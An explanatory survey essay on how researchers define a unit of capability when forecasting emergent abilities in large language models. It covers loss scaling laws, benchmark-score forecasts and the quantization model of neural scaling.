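# What Counts as a Single Capability When Predicting Its Emergence

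## Why a forecast of emergence needs a unit

A capability is something a model can do, such as adding two numbers or translating a sentence. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, tend to gain capabilities as developers increase the scale of training, meaning the number of parameters (adjustable values in the network), the amount of text, the number of training steps and the total computation. Researchers use the word emergence when a capability that is absent from small models appears in large ones. Some of these capabilities could be dangerous, and large models are expensive to train, so people want to forecast which capabilities will appear and at what scale.

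A forecast of emergence assumes that we can say where one capability ends and the next begins, but researchers have no agreed way to do this. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, compares three conceptions of a capability: reliable performance over a stated range of inputs, a computation inside the network, and a hidden factor that explains why some models score better than others. Other researchers use the quantum, a supposed piece of skill or knowledge that a network has learned either fully or not at all. Even people who agree on the general idea count capabilities differently. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) sorts what language models do into 14 domains and 91 subskills, while one well-known catalogue of only emergent abilities has 137 entries.

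### Loss and benchmark scores

One quantity, the loss, can be forecast without deciding what counts as a single capability. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The penalty for each prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that did come next. A probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives about 4.6. The loss is the average penalty over a large body of text, and lower is better.

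Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss falls along a smooth curve called a power law. When model size is the only bottleneck, loss is proportional to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters. Doubling N therefore multiplies the loss by about 0.95. For well-allocated compute the exponent is 0.050, so that ten times the compute takes roughly 11 per cent off the loss. The usual form today adds a floor that no amount of scale gets below:

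L(C) = L∞ + A·C^(−α)

Here C is model size, data or compute, L∞ is the floor, and A and α are constants fitted to the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, treats this formula as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, because the slope varies between training regimes. The fit can also fail within one family of models. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured an exponent of 0.083 on six models from the open Pythia family and left out the seventh and largest, which did not lie on the curve.

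The loss curve is a good forecast by this field's standards. Because it averages over all capabilities, it doesn't require a list of them, but it also gives little help in predicting any one of them. Suppose that one token in ten thousand continues a numbered list, and that a model learns to do this, cutting its loss on those tokens from 3 to nearly 0. The overall loss drops by about 0.0003, which is too small to notice on the graph.

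The smallest thing researchers can score when testing a capability is an item, meaning one question or one next-token prediction. A benchmark task is a named set of items that they score together. The best-known collection of tasks in this debate is BIG-bench, for which 450 researchers assembled 204 tasks, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* A metric is the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. Exact match, for example, gives credit only when the whole answer is right, whereas the probability of the right answer can rise while the model still gets every answer wrong. Researchers can also average across many tests, as in the MMLU benchmark, which pools 57 tests on subjects from law to mathematics into one number. The granularity of a measurement is how finely researchers divide performance before measuring it.

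Developers save copies of a network during training, called checkpoints, and scoring a series of them shows when the score rose within a single run. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, used this method to follow one network as it learned to turn numerals into English number names. Comparisons between model sizes are harder to interpret because each size is a separate run with its own random starting point, or seed, and runs that differ only in seed can learn different things. A jump from one size to the next may be partly due to chance. Michaud and colleagues raise this concern about their own curves for single tokens, and note that several runs at each size would help settle it.

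### What Wei and colleagues counted as an ability

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reviews the competing definitions of emergence and reports that the most widely used one comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). Wei and colleagues define an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack. They add that, on a graph of performance against scale, scores stay close to random guessing up to some threshold and then rise well above chance. They give "emergent" a fairly definite meaning but do not define "ability".

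In practice, Wei and colleagues mostly counted whatever a benchmark had a name for as an ability. Their table of emergent abilities has one entry for adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and another for four- and five-digit numbers, yet the average over all 57 MMLU tests is also a single entry. MMLU appears twice more, for other model families and for subsets of 26 and 30 topics. The table also lists methods of prompting and further training, such as chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user gets the model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Wei and colleagues count such a method as an emergent ability if it brings no benefit until the model is large enough.

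Eight-digit addition is listed with an emergence point of 40 million parameters, the size at which writing out the working began to help a model with extra training in doing so. Four- and five-digit addition is listed at 175 billion parameters, for OpenAI's GPT-3 answering directly after a few examples. A reader who took both entries as facts about "addition" would wrongly conclude that the longer sums are several thousand times easier.

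They also sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand into those that improved smoothly, those that emerged, those on which no model beat chance, and a remainder. They acknowledge that "near-random" has no precise cutoff, so two of them went through the tasks together and labelled as emergent only those on which they confidently agreed. The arithmetic tasks fell into different classes. Simple arithmetic improved smoothly. Modified arithmetic emerged with GPT-3 or LaMDA (a Google model), elementary mathematics questions emerged only with Google's later PaLM, and multistep arithmetic stayed flat for every model. The task named "arithmetic" emerged at about a billion parameters and fitted none of the main classes. So we can't say from these data when arithmetic emerged. "Arithmetic" may be too broad a category and the single task the right unit, but forecasts would then cover only the tasks that somebody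 happened to write, however broad or narrow those are.

### One skill under several descriptions

A numbered list in a document is a simple example for comparing the alternatives. After entry 14 ends and a new line begins, a good model puts nearly all of its probability on "15".

The smallest unit is one item, a single next-token prediction with a low penalty, which is weak evidence on its own. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against inferring a capability from a single item, since a failure may come from ambiguous wording or from the software that extracts the answer. It proposes looking for stable patterns across groups of similar items instead.

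The prediction could also be part of a benchmark task. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, built one from 118 short sequences of weekdays, months, ordinals and numbers up to 99, with the next member as the right answer. A person chose to group "Tuesday" after "Monday" with "15" after "14", and someone else might have kept them apart.

Michaud and colleagues grouped tokens by how a small network predicts them and identified continuing a numerical sequence as a candidate quantum.

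Researchers who study a network's internals describe the same skill as a set of attention patterns. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, found heads that take the internal representation of "Monday" and make the model more likely to output "Tuesday", and that do the same for numbers, months and letters. On this description, the skill is a piece of the network's machinery, called a circuit, and a model has the skill if it contains that circuit.

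The last description is about a model's general ability and has little to do with lists. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and a statistician can summarise this correlation with a few hidden quantities, called latent abilities, much as psychologists do with human test scores. The "15" is then one item among thousands, each of which slightly raises or lowers the estimate of a model's general ability.

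### What a forecast has to fix

Nobody can check the forecast "models will learn to continue lists at ten billion parameters" as it stands. The forecaster first has to choose a unit of prediction, such as an item, a task, a quantum, a circuit or a latent ability. They also need a score, a threshold above which a model counts as having the capability, and a horizontal axis, such as parameters, training steps, compute or release date. The emergence point is the first point on that axis where the score passes the threshold.

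Three-digit addition shows how much hangs on this. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, cite accuracies of 1 per cent for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent at 13 billion and 80 per cent at 175 billion. The first of these models to pass is then:

- with a threshold of 5 per cent correct, the one with 13 billion parameters;
- with a threshold of 50 per cent correct, the one with 175 billion parameters.

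The models and their answers are the same on both lines. Published accounts disagree about which step counts as emergence. Wei and colleagues give 13 billion parameters as the emergence point for three-digit addition and subtraction, while Krakauer and colleagues describe the step to 8 per cent as slight and the step to 80 per cent as the sudden one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds on the probability that a model solves a problem, a lower one for practical impossibility and a higher one for reliable success. "Emerges" could mean crossing either threshold, and a model may spend a long stretch of scaling between them.

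Changing the unit also moves the point of emergence. The table's entry rises from 13 billion parameters for three-digit sums to 175 billion for sums of four and five digits. Changing the metric moves the point too. Wei and colleagues found that, on six BIG-bench tasks they class as emergent, loss on the right answers was already improving at model sizes where the ordinary scores were near chance. Other researchers have since argued that sudden emergence is largely an artefact of such choices.

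A forecast also depends on whether emergence is plotted against parameters, training compute or release date. DeepMind's models Gopher and Chinchilla both show emergence on MMLU at about 5 × 10²³ operations of training compute, although Gopher has 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla has 70 billion. Compute doesn't always predict emergence, though. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA did not, despite using less training compute than either, perhaps because of better data. The scale needed for an ability also falls once researchers know what they are looking for. Learning to follow instructions through extra training at first seemed to need 68 billion parameters, but another group soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. Plotting against release date includes all such improvements, which suits someone forecasting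 what will exist in two years, but it doesn't separate the effect of scale from everything else.

### What one would want of a unit

A useful unit is one that a forecaster can name before it appears. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out in an explainer on emergence that nobody can predict a capability they did not think to measure. Benchmark tasks meet this requirement reasonably well, provided the test already exists. Wei and colleagues could list dozens of BIG-bench tasks that every model of the time failed and that might emerge later. When researchers discover a unit by examining the internals of a trained network, they can name it only after some model has it, though they might then use it to make forecasts about other models.

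Measurements on small models can help forecast a capability in a large one only if the capability is the same thing in both. The evidence on list continuation is mixed. Gould and colleagues found successor heads in models of several designs, ranging from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. Xu compared three models that each use about a billion parameters per token, and switched off five heads chosen for one attention pattern. Accuracy on the sequence task fell by 38 and 81 percentage points in two of the models but by only 2 in the third, which relied most on heads attending to the preceding token. Switching off random heads in the same layers also lowered accuracy in the first two models, by 21 and 58 points on average, which makes the contrast less clear. The results still suggest that different parts can produce the same skill in different models.

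The unit should also matter to someone. CSET observes that a model that almost performs a task is not much more useful than one that cannot perform it at all. Jason Wei has defended the early reports of emergence on similar grounds. According to Quanta Magazine, he argues that in arithmetic only the right answer counts. A forecast of the probability of each correct digit may well be more accurate, but people want to know whether the model will get the whole answer right.

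These goals conflict, and the views below rank them differently. People who forecast benchmark tasks care most that the unit can be named in advance and is useful. Those who look for quanta or circuits put more weight on whether it recurs across models, even if it is as small as counting from 14 to 15. A latent ability puts very different models on one scale, but a model's position on that scale doesn't show which particular things it can do.

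## The view that a capability is a benchmark task

Forecasters usually predict a particular capability by predicting a score on a named test. On this view the task is the capability, so a model can write short programs if it solves enough of the Python problems in HumanEval. The practical case for this view is good, though few people would defend it as a theory of what an ability is.

A forecaster can publish the questions, the marking rule and a predicted score before anyone has trained the model, and anybody can check the prediction afterwards. This needs no theory of what goes on inside the network, and someone who can only send questions to a model over the internet can still score it. Task scores are also fairly close to what people outside the field want to know. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, point out that policymakers need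 time to prepare for models that could deceive people or write malicious software, and that developers and investors have to plan around what future models will do. A regulator who worries about malicious software would get more use from a forecast of how many hacking exercises in a set next year's models will complete than from a forecast about attention heads.

A published test can end up in a model's training data. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), parts of BIG-bench accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI left that benchmark out of its results.

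### From small models to a predicted score

To forecast a task score, a developer first trains a series of small models with the same recipe, or takes checkpoints from a single run, and records each model's loss and its score on the task. A scaling law gives the loss that a larger model should reach with the planned compute. A second curve, which the developer fits to the pairs of loss and score, turns that predicted loss into a predicted score. The second curve is often S-shaped (logistic), because scores start at the level of guessing and end at a ceiling. One version is

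score = c + (m − c) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

where L is the loss, c is the score from guessing, m is the ceiling, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between them, and k sets how steep the rise is.

Suppose a test has four options per question, a ceiling of 95 per cent, k = 10 and L₀ = 2.0. A model with a loss of 2.5 scores 25.5 per cent, one with 2.3 scores 28 per cent, and one with 1.9 scores 76 per cent. On a test of 400 questions, luck typically moves a score near chance by about two points either way. A forecaster who has only the first two models can barely distinguish their scores from random guessing, and is unlikely to locate L₀.

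*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) identifies two assumptions behind this method: that a model's average loss is enough to predict its scores, and that the relation between loss and score is logistic. Researchers disagree about the first. Snell and colleagues found that models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters did about equally well on a task once they had reached the same loss. *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports exceptions. On the CEval benchmark, smaller models could beat larger ones at the same loss. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, models trained with a constant learning rate (the size of each adjustment in training) did better at the same loss than models whose learning rate tapered off. Loss may be a good proxy for ability only when the training recipe stays the same.

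For multiple-choice tests, forecasters also have to predict how the probabilities of the wrong options change with scale, as *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* explains. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.35 answers correctly if the rest is spread evenly over the other three options, but incorrectly if one of them has 0.4.

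### GPT-4's coding score

Some forecasters skip the loss and fit the score directly against compute. OpenAI did this for GPT-4. Before training finished, it registered predictions of how often the model would solve HumanEval problems, based on models that had used at most a thousandth of the compute. The pass rate of a problem is the share of attempts that succeed, and OpenAI found that it roughly followed

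−E_P[log(pass rate)] = α·C^(−k)

The left side is the negative logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over a group of problems P. C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. As compute grows, the average falls towards zero, so the pass rates approach one.

OpenAI left the benchmark's 15 hardest problems out of its forecast and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The prediction for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

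OpenAI had to exclude some problems because the formula averages the logarithms of pass rates. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single problem that a small model never solves makes the average minus infinity. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It suspected that the same law holds for the rest, but had no way to estimate their pass rates. Its forecast thus covered how reliable models would become at problems they could already solve occasionally. OpenAI also gave Hindsight Neglect as an example of a task that is harder to forecast. Performance on this test had fallen as models got larger, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

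### Forecasting before any model succeeds

Snell and colleagues studied the harder case, in which the available models still perform at chance. They fine-tuned models, meaning they trained them further on examples of the task. A fine-tuned model starts to beat chance at a higher loss, and so at a smaller scale, than a model that sees only a few examples in its prompt. Training on more examples lowers that scale further. They varied the number of examples, measured how the emergence point moved, and extrapolated to the case of almost no fine-tuning.

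They describe the score as a flat line with a bend in it:

score = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

Here B is the floor, A is the slope after the bend, and E is the loss at which the score starts to rise. The position of the bend depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k·(log D)^α + C

The predicted emergence point for a model without fine-tuning comes from fitting all the constants together and then setting D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt.

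The tests were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (questions about everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). Snell and colleagues fitted the law to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, which scored at or near chance on all four tests, and checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. Every prediction fell within 0.1 nats of the true emergence point (a nat is the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms). They then withheld the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. The first model to show emergence had used 4.3 times as much compute as the models needed for a successful forecast on MMLU, 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 times on CoLA and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA.

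These distances are short compared with OpenAI's factor of a thousand, as Snell and colleagues acknowledge. The margin of 0.1 nats also allows large errors in model size. They applied the method to APPS, a set of hard programming problems, and predicted emergence about 0.15 nats beyond Meta's 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, which solved 0.16 per cent of the problems. They estimated that this corresponds to a model with about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. At that rate, an error of 0.1 nats could put a forecast out by a factor of nearly three in model size. They could not check the APPS forecast because they had no larger LLaMA 2.

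It is also unclear whether the fine-tuned model has the same capability as the larger one that needs no fine-tuning. Fine-tuning might speed up a change that scale would have brought anyway, or it might only bring out something the model could already do. Snell and colleagues don't settle which. This doesn't matter to someone who equates the capability with the task, since both models pass the same test. But the extrapolation works only if the two models' capabilities are closely related, and fine-tuning may help less with tasks that combine many skills, such as those AI agents carry out.

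### One score, several abilities

The main objection from within this approach is that a benchmark mixes items that have little in common. A word problem might describe a baker who fills three trays with twelve rolls each and gives five away. To answer it, a model has to read the story, plan the steps and do the sums, and it can fail at any of these. A GSM8K score combines all such failures. OpenAI's report describes another benchmark, DROP, as "Reading comprehension & arithmetic". If arithmetic limits the smallest models and planning limits the mid-sized ones, a curve fitted to the small models' scores mostly forecasts arithmetic.

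Even when benchmark items all test the same thing, they can differ in difficulty, and averaging them can hide progress on the harder ones. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) reports pass rates on two HumanEval problems for models with between 0.03 and 1.5 billion parameters. The pass rate on the easier problem rises from 0.4 to 80 per cent. On the harder one it is zero for the three smallest models, 0.06 per cent at 0.5 billion parameters and 0.8 per cent at 1.5 billion. The average of the two reaches about 40 per cent, nearly all of it from the easier problem. This hides the thirteenfold rise in the harder problem's pass rate over the last threefold increase in model size, which a forecaster would need to know about once the easier problem's pass rate can rise no further.

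Performance on easy and hard items can even move in opposite directions as models grow. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU and divided the questions into ten groups by difficulty. Their score was based on the probability of the right option rather than the number of right answers. On the easy questions, performance rose with scale, then fell, then rose again. On the hard ones, it fell at first and rose later. The two trends roughly cancelled among the smaller models, so the overall score stayed flat, then rose sharply once both groups were improving. On a hard question about where heat "doesn't" flow, small models tended to favour answers that would be right without the negation, a mistake that requires some understanding.

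Some of this mirror image may come from the method. Wu and Lo rank questions by how well models below the emergence threshold answered them, so the hard group is by definition the questions those models got wrong. As small models become more confident, their scores should drop on these questions and rise on the others, whatever the cause. The ranking method does not explain the later recovery.

Wu and Lo also use the pattern to forecast performance. They fit one curve to the easiest third of the questions and another to the hardest third, using only models below the threshold, and average the two. On MMLU and two BIG-bench tasks, this predicted the jump better than a single S-curve did. But they chose the shapes of the curves after seeing the pattern, and a U-shaped curve for the hard questions is bound to turn upwards eventually, so this is an easier test of the method than a new benchmark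 would be.

### Regrouping the items

Xu and colleagues at ByteDance accept the objection and group items by how their pass rates change with model size. They trained nine models, ranging from 122 million to 70 billion parameters, and used the eight smaller ones to predict the performance of the largest. Each smaller model attempted every item 100 times. An item's pass rates, ordered from the smallest model to the largest, form a vector, and the researchers clustered items with similar vectors.

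The clustering algorithm is a modified MeanShift, which finds dense groups of points without needing the number of clusters in advance. After each pass, the algorithm removes items too far from their cluster's centre, breaks up clusters of fewer than ten items, and runs again on the leftover items until nothing changes. Tight clusters matter because loss averages logarithms, whereas a score averages successes. If two items have pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 50 per cent, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to only 30 per cent. This gap disappears as the items become alike, and a scaling law derived from loss then describes the score.

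For each cluster Xu and colleagues fit

score = g + (1 − g)·e^(−aC^(−b) − c)

in which C is compute, g is the score from guessing, a and b set how the score grows, and c limits how high it can go. They drop clusters whose fitted constants suggest that scale does little or that the ceiling is very low. They extrapolate the others and take an average weighted by size. A last curve converts the score on these predictable items into a score on the whole benchmark.

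Across eight benchmarks, the forecasts for the 70-billion-parameter model were off by 1.55 percentage points on average and by 2.68 at worst. Predicting from loss gave an average error of 5.29 points, and a single curve from compute to score gave 3.10. The 70-billion-parameter model used about 27 times the compute of the largest model in the fit, based on published model sizes and token counts. The errors were larger for a model with a different architecture, at 3.11 points on average and 8.11 at worst.

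Xu and colleagues obtained the headline figure by using the results of Qwen2-72B, another developer's model of about the same size as the target, to constrain the last curve. Qwen2-72B scored within two points of the target on four of the eight benchmarks. Without its results, the average error was 2.65 points and the largest was 4.98. Those figures are the better guide for a developer building the largest model yet, who has no model of similar size to use.

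The unit here is probably no longer the benchmark. Xu and colleagues forecast a benchmark score, but they do it by extrapolating performance on clusters of items that have no names and exist only relative to a particular series of models. Their algorithm failed to place between 4 per cent of items (on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU) and 34 per cent (on BBH, a selection of hard BIG-bench tasks) in any cluster. These include every item that no small model ever solved, for which Xu and colleagues say they cannot estimate when emergence will occur. Such items enter the forecast only through the last curve, which assumes that performance on them will keep tracking performance on the others as it has in existing models. That assumption seems fair for predicting an average, but less safe for predicting a new capability, which one would expect to appear in the items that no model can yet solve.

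### How often task forecasts fail

Successful forecasts of a few chosen benchmarks don't show how often the method works. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported good results. On 18 of them, or 39 per cent, scores improved along a straight line once the loss was suitably transformed. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were too noisy, showed no trend, or rose in a sudden S-shaped step.

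This is a count of curve shapes, and it doesn't mean that 61 per cent of forecasts would fail. Performance that rises in a step may still follow an S-curve, though the curve is hard to extrapolate from its flat part.

The shape of the trend also depended on details of the experiment, which is more worrying for anyone who takes the task as the unit. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. CommonsenseQA scores went up and down with scale in one group's data but followed a clean law in the other's. The groups differed in model design and prompts, and one gave fewer answer options per question. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Switching the text used to measure loss from web pages to computer code even reversed which of two training datasets looked better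 for a conversational question-answering task. "CommonsenseQA" is evidently not specific enough as a unit of prediction, so a forecaster also has to fix the format and the scoring software.

Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice, and there is evidence against it. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports that a law with two fitted constants accurately describes task accuracy as a function of training budget when the ratio of training tokens to parameters is fixed. The experiments used models of up to 17 billion parameters. Both results could be right if scores are predictable within one carefully controlled series of models but much less so across different series.

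A forecast also depends on how close the fitted models are to the target in compute. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) replays a forecast of GSM8K pass rates for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, using at each stage only models trained with less compute. The fitted constants stabilized only when the fit included models within about a factor of a hundred of the target's compute.

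Part of the trouble may start earlier, in the forecast of the loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted loss laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them at 268 million. The result depended mainly on how thoroughly they searched for good training settings, such as the learning rate. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they could not recover a law. With 64 they could see one but only imprecisely, and with 256 they got an accurate one. Small models are unusually sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of random settings came close to the best achievable loss, against 28.1 per cent at 134 million. A thorough search is feasible at this scale, since one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

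Even well-tuned scaling laws gave diverging predictions when extended far beyond the data, because small sampling errors grow the further a law is extrapolated. The study doesn't test task forecasts, and it repeats the 39 per cent figure as a reason to distrust them. But an error in the predicted loss also affects the predicted score, and the steep part of an S-curve magnifies it. In the four-option example above, predicting a loss of 1.9 instead of 2.0 raises the predicted score from 60 to 76 per cent.

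Another response is to keep the task but change the measurement. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, note that small models can have indistinguishable accuracies on hard reasoning tasks, which leaves no trend to fit. They feed the model an expert's worked solution and record, at each token, measures such as the model's uncertainty and how highly it ranks the expert's next token. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still rank the right next token highly. When they extrapolated from early checkpoints over an 18-fold increase in compute, these measures roughly halved the error of existing methods. They still forecast benchmark performance, but they now use evidence from single steps within an item.

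### Skills sorted by hand

People can also regroup items by what they seem to require, without looking at how models score. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* calls its groups capability slices. Items in a slice share the information the model has to work from, the type of task, the operations needed to solve it, and the required form of the answer. The form of the answer helped explain why one model's BBH score fell by 47 per cent after further training. The model often gave the right answer but kept writing, because a fault in training had stopped it learning when to end. Fixing the fault raised the score from 25 to 66 per cent with no change to the training data. A forecaster who treated BBH as a measure of reasoning would have recorded the loss of a capability that the model still had.

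The 91 subskills in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* are broader and come from research on human cognition. They fall into three layers. The bottom layer has perception, attention and memory, the middle includes language and reasoning, and the top includes planning and moral reasoning. The taxonomy does not claim that models acquire the layers in order, which would make forecasting easier, and its proposed dependencies between layers remain untested. The paper also points to models that do well on advanced reasoning but still make mistakes in counting. The subskill labels are easier to understand than Xu and colleagues' anonymous clusters, and a person can write them down before any model exists. However, two items with the same label may not improve together, whereas the items in a cluster have done so in real models.

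## The view that a capability is a discrete quantum of learning

Michaud and colleagues propose that two items start to improve at the same scale because both depend on the same quantum, meaning a fact, algorithm or other basic skill that a network has either learned or not learned. Grouping items by how their scores rise, or by the skills they seem to need, doesn't explain this shared timing. The term "quantum" comes from Max Planck's assumption that energy comes in indivisible packets. On this view, a benchmark task is a loose collection of quanta, and a larger model does better because it has learned more of them.

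### The hypothesis and its scaling law

Michaud and colleagues assume that predicting text breaks down into a countable list of quanta. Some of these reduce the loss more than others, so a well-trained network should learn them in order of usefulness, and scale determines how far down the list it gets. They also assume that use frequencies follow a power law. The use frequency of a quantum is the share of tokens on which it helps prediction. For the quantum in place k on the list, it is

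p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive constant, and ζ(α+1) is the sum 1 + 2^(−(α+1)) + 3^(−(α+1)) + …, which makes the frequencies add up to one.

In the simplest version of the model, every token depends on exactly one quantum. The average loss on a quantum's tokens is b before the network learns it and a afterwards. Once the network has learned the first n quanta, its overall loss is

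L_n = a + (b − a)·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of tokens that depend on quanta the network still lacks. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

L_n ≈ a + (b − a)·n^(−α) / (α·ζ(α+1))

so the excess loss, meaning the part above the floor a, shrinks as n^(−α). The result doesn't depend much on a and b being the same for every quantum. When Michaud and colleagues let rarer quanta start from a higher loss, they still got a power law, in one case with a small logarithmic correction.

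A forecast also requires an estimate of n, the number of quanta a network learns with given resources. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the parameter count N, and excess loss falls as N^(−α). Suppose instead that data is the limit, and that a network learns a quantum after training on τ examples that use it. A training set of D examples contains about D·p_k examples for quantum k, so the last quantum learned is the one for which D·p_n = τ. Since p_n falls as n^(−(α+1)), n grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and excess loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)). Excess loss falls with the same exponent in training steps if the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often it is used.

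If α = 1 and learning a quantum cuts the loss on its tokens from 3 to 1, the most useful quantum is needed for 61 per cent of tokens, the second for 15 per cent and the tenth for 0.6 per cent. A network that has learned the first ten quanta lacks the one needed for 5.8 per cent of tokens, so its loss is about 1.12. With a hundred quanta, that share falls to 0.6 per cent and the loss to about 1.01. If each quantum takes 1,000 parameters, going from ten quanta to a hundred requires ten times the parameters, from 10,000 to 100,000. If each takes 50 examples of its use to learn, the same step requires a hundred times the data, from about 8,200 examples to 820,000.

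Language has a much smaller exponent, which Michaud and colleagues measured as 0.083 on the Pythia models. At that value, the most useful quantum would help predict about 8 per cent of tokens, and a network would need about 4,200 times as many quanta to halve its excess loss. Even a network with a million quanta would lack the relevant one on about 30 per cent of tokens. If the model is right, language involves an enormous number of rare skills, and any list of capabilities a person could write would cover very few of them.

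Under the model, anyone who could estimate how often a skill would help to predict the training text could work out when a network should learn it. With α = 0.083, a skill that helps one-hundredth as often as another should need a hundred times as much data, or about 70 times as many parameters. Michaud and colleagues suggest this kind of forecast but did not try it on a language model. They also suggest that a benchmark score jumps if the task depends on one quantum or on several that are close together in the list, and rises gradually if the task needs quanta that are far apart.

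### Multitask sparse parity

To show that this mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset, multitask sparse parity, in which they knew the quanta. Each input has 500 control bits followed by 100 task bits. Exactly one control bit is on, and its position determines which of 500 subtasks the network must do. In each subtask, the network must compute the parity of three particular task bits, such as the 4th, 31st and 77th. The parity is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The network has to learn from examples which three bits each subtask uses. The subtasks' frequencies follow the power law above, so some are much more common than others.

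"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" describes experiments on networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons. The frequencies of the subtasks in the training data followed a power law with exponent α + 1, where α was 0.4 for most of the results. The average loss fell smoothly along a power law as the number of neurons, examples or training steps increased, but the loss on a single subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped. The networks learned common subtasks at smaller scales than rare ones. The average looked smooth because the drops came at different points.

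Parity is a favourable case for the hypothesis. A network that has found two of the three relevant bits can do no better than chance, so learning is bound to look abrupt. The experiment shows that abrupt learning of many subtasks can produce a smooth power law, but it doesn't establish whether language is made of subtasks like these.

Even here, some of the measured exponents missed the predictions. With α = 0.4, the theory predicted that loss would fall with training steps at an exponent of 0.29, but the measured exponent was 0.45. Rare subtasks took longer to learn than common ones, but by less than the theory assumes, with learning time growing as p^(−0.81) rather than p^(−1). The exponent for parameters was somewhat below α when α was small and above it when α was large. The exponent for data was too high when α was small, perhaps because the researchers measured it when overall loss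 was lowest, before the network had learned some of the rarer subtasks. When they included subtasks learned after that point, the number learned grew with data roughly as predicted. The theory therefore describes the mechanism fairly well, but inferring the frequencies of skills from a measured exponent requires care.

Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, replaced the network with equations they could solve, in which each skill grows along its own S-curve at a speed set by its frequency. They calibrated the equations on a network with a single skill, which it needed about 800 examples and four hidden neurons to learn, and could then predict roughly when each of five skills would emerge in another network. Similar forecasts would be useful for language models, but the method relies on the skills not interacting. The network also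 took longer than the equations predicted to perfect a skill once it had started learning it, because its neurons learned at different rates.

### Tokens that depend on one quantum or many

If every token of ordinary text depended on one quantum, the losses on single tokens would fall into two groups, according to whether the network had learned the relevant quantum. Michaud and colleagues checked this by scoring Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. Losses near zero were the most common, and larger models had more of them, but the losses did not split cleanly into two groups. Most of the average loss came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, where the model gave the right token a probability between one in 32 and about one in a thousand.

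Michaud and colleagues also plotted the loss on individual tokens against model size. On a few tokens the loss dropped at one size and barely changed elsewhere, but on most it improved at several sizes. They describe the difference with two terms from genetics. A monogenic token depends on a single quantum, as cystic fibrosis depends on a single gene, whereas a polygenic token depends on several, each of which lowers the loss a little when the network learns it. Tokens fall on a spectrum between the two, and on this reading most of language is polygenic.

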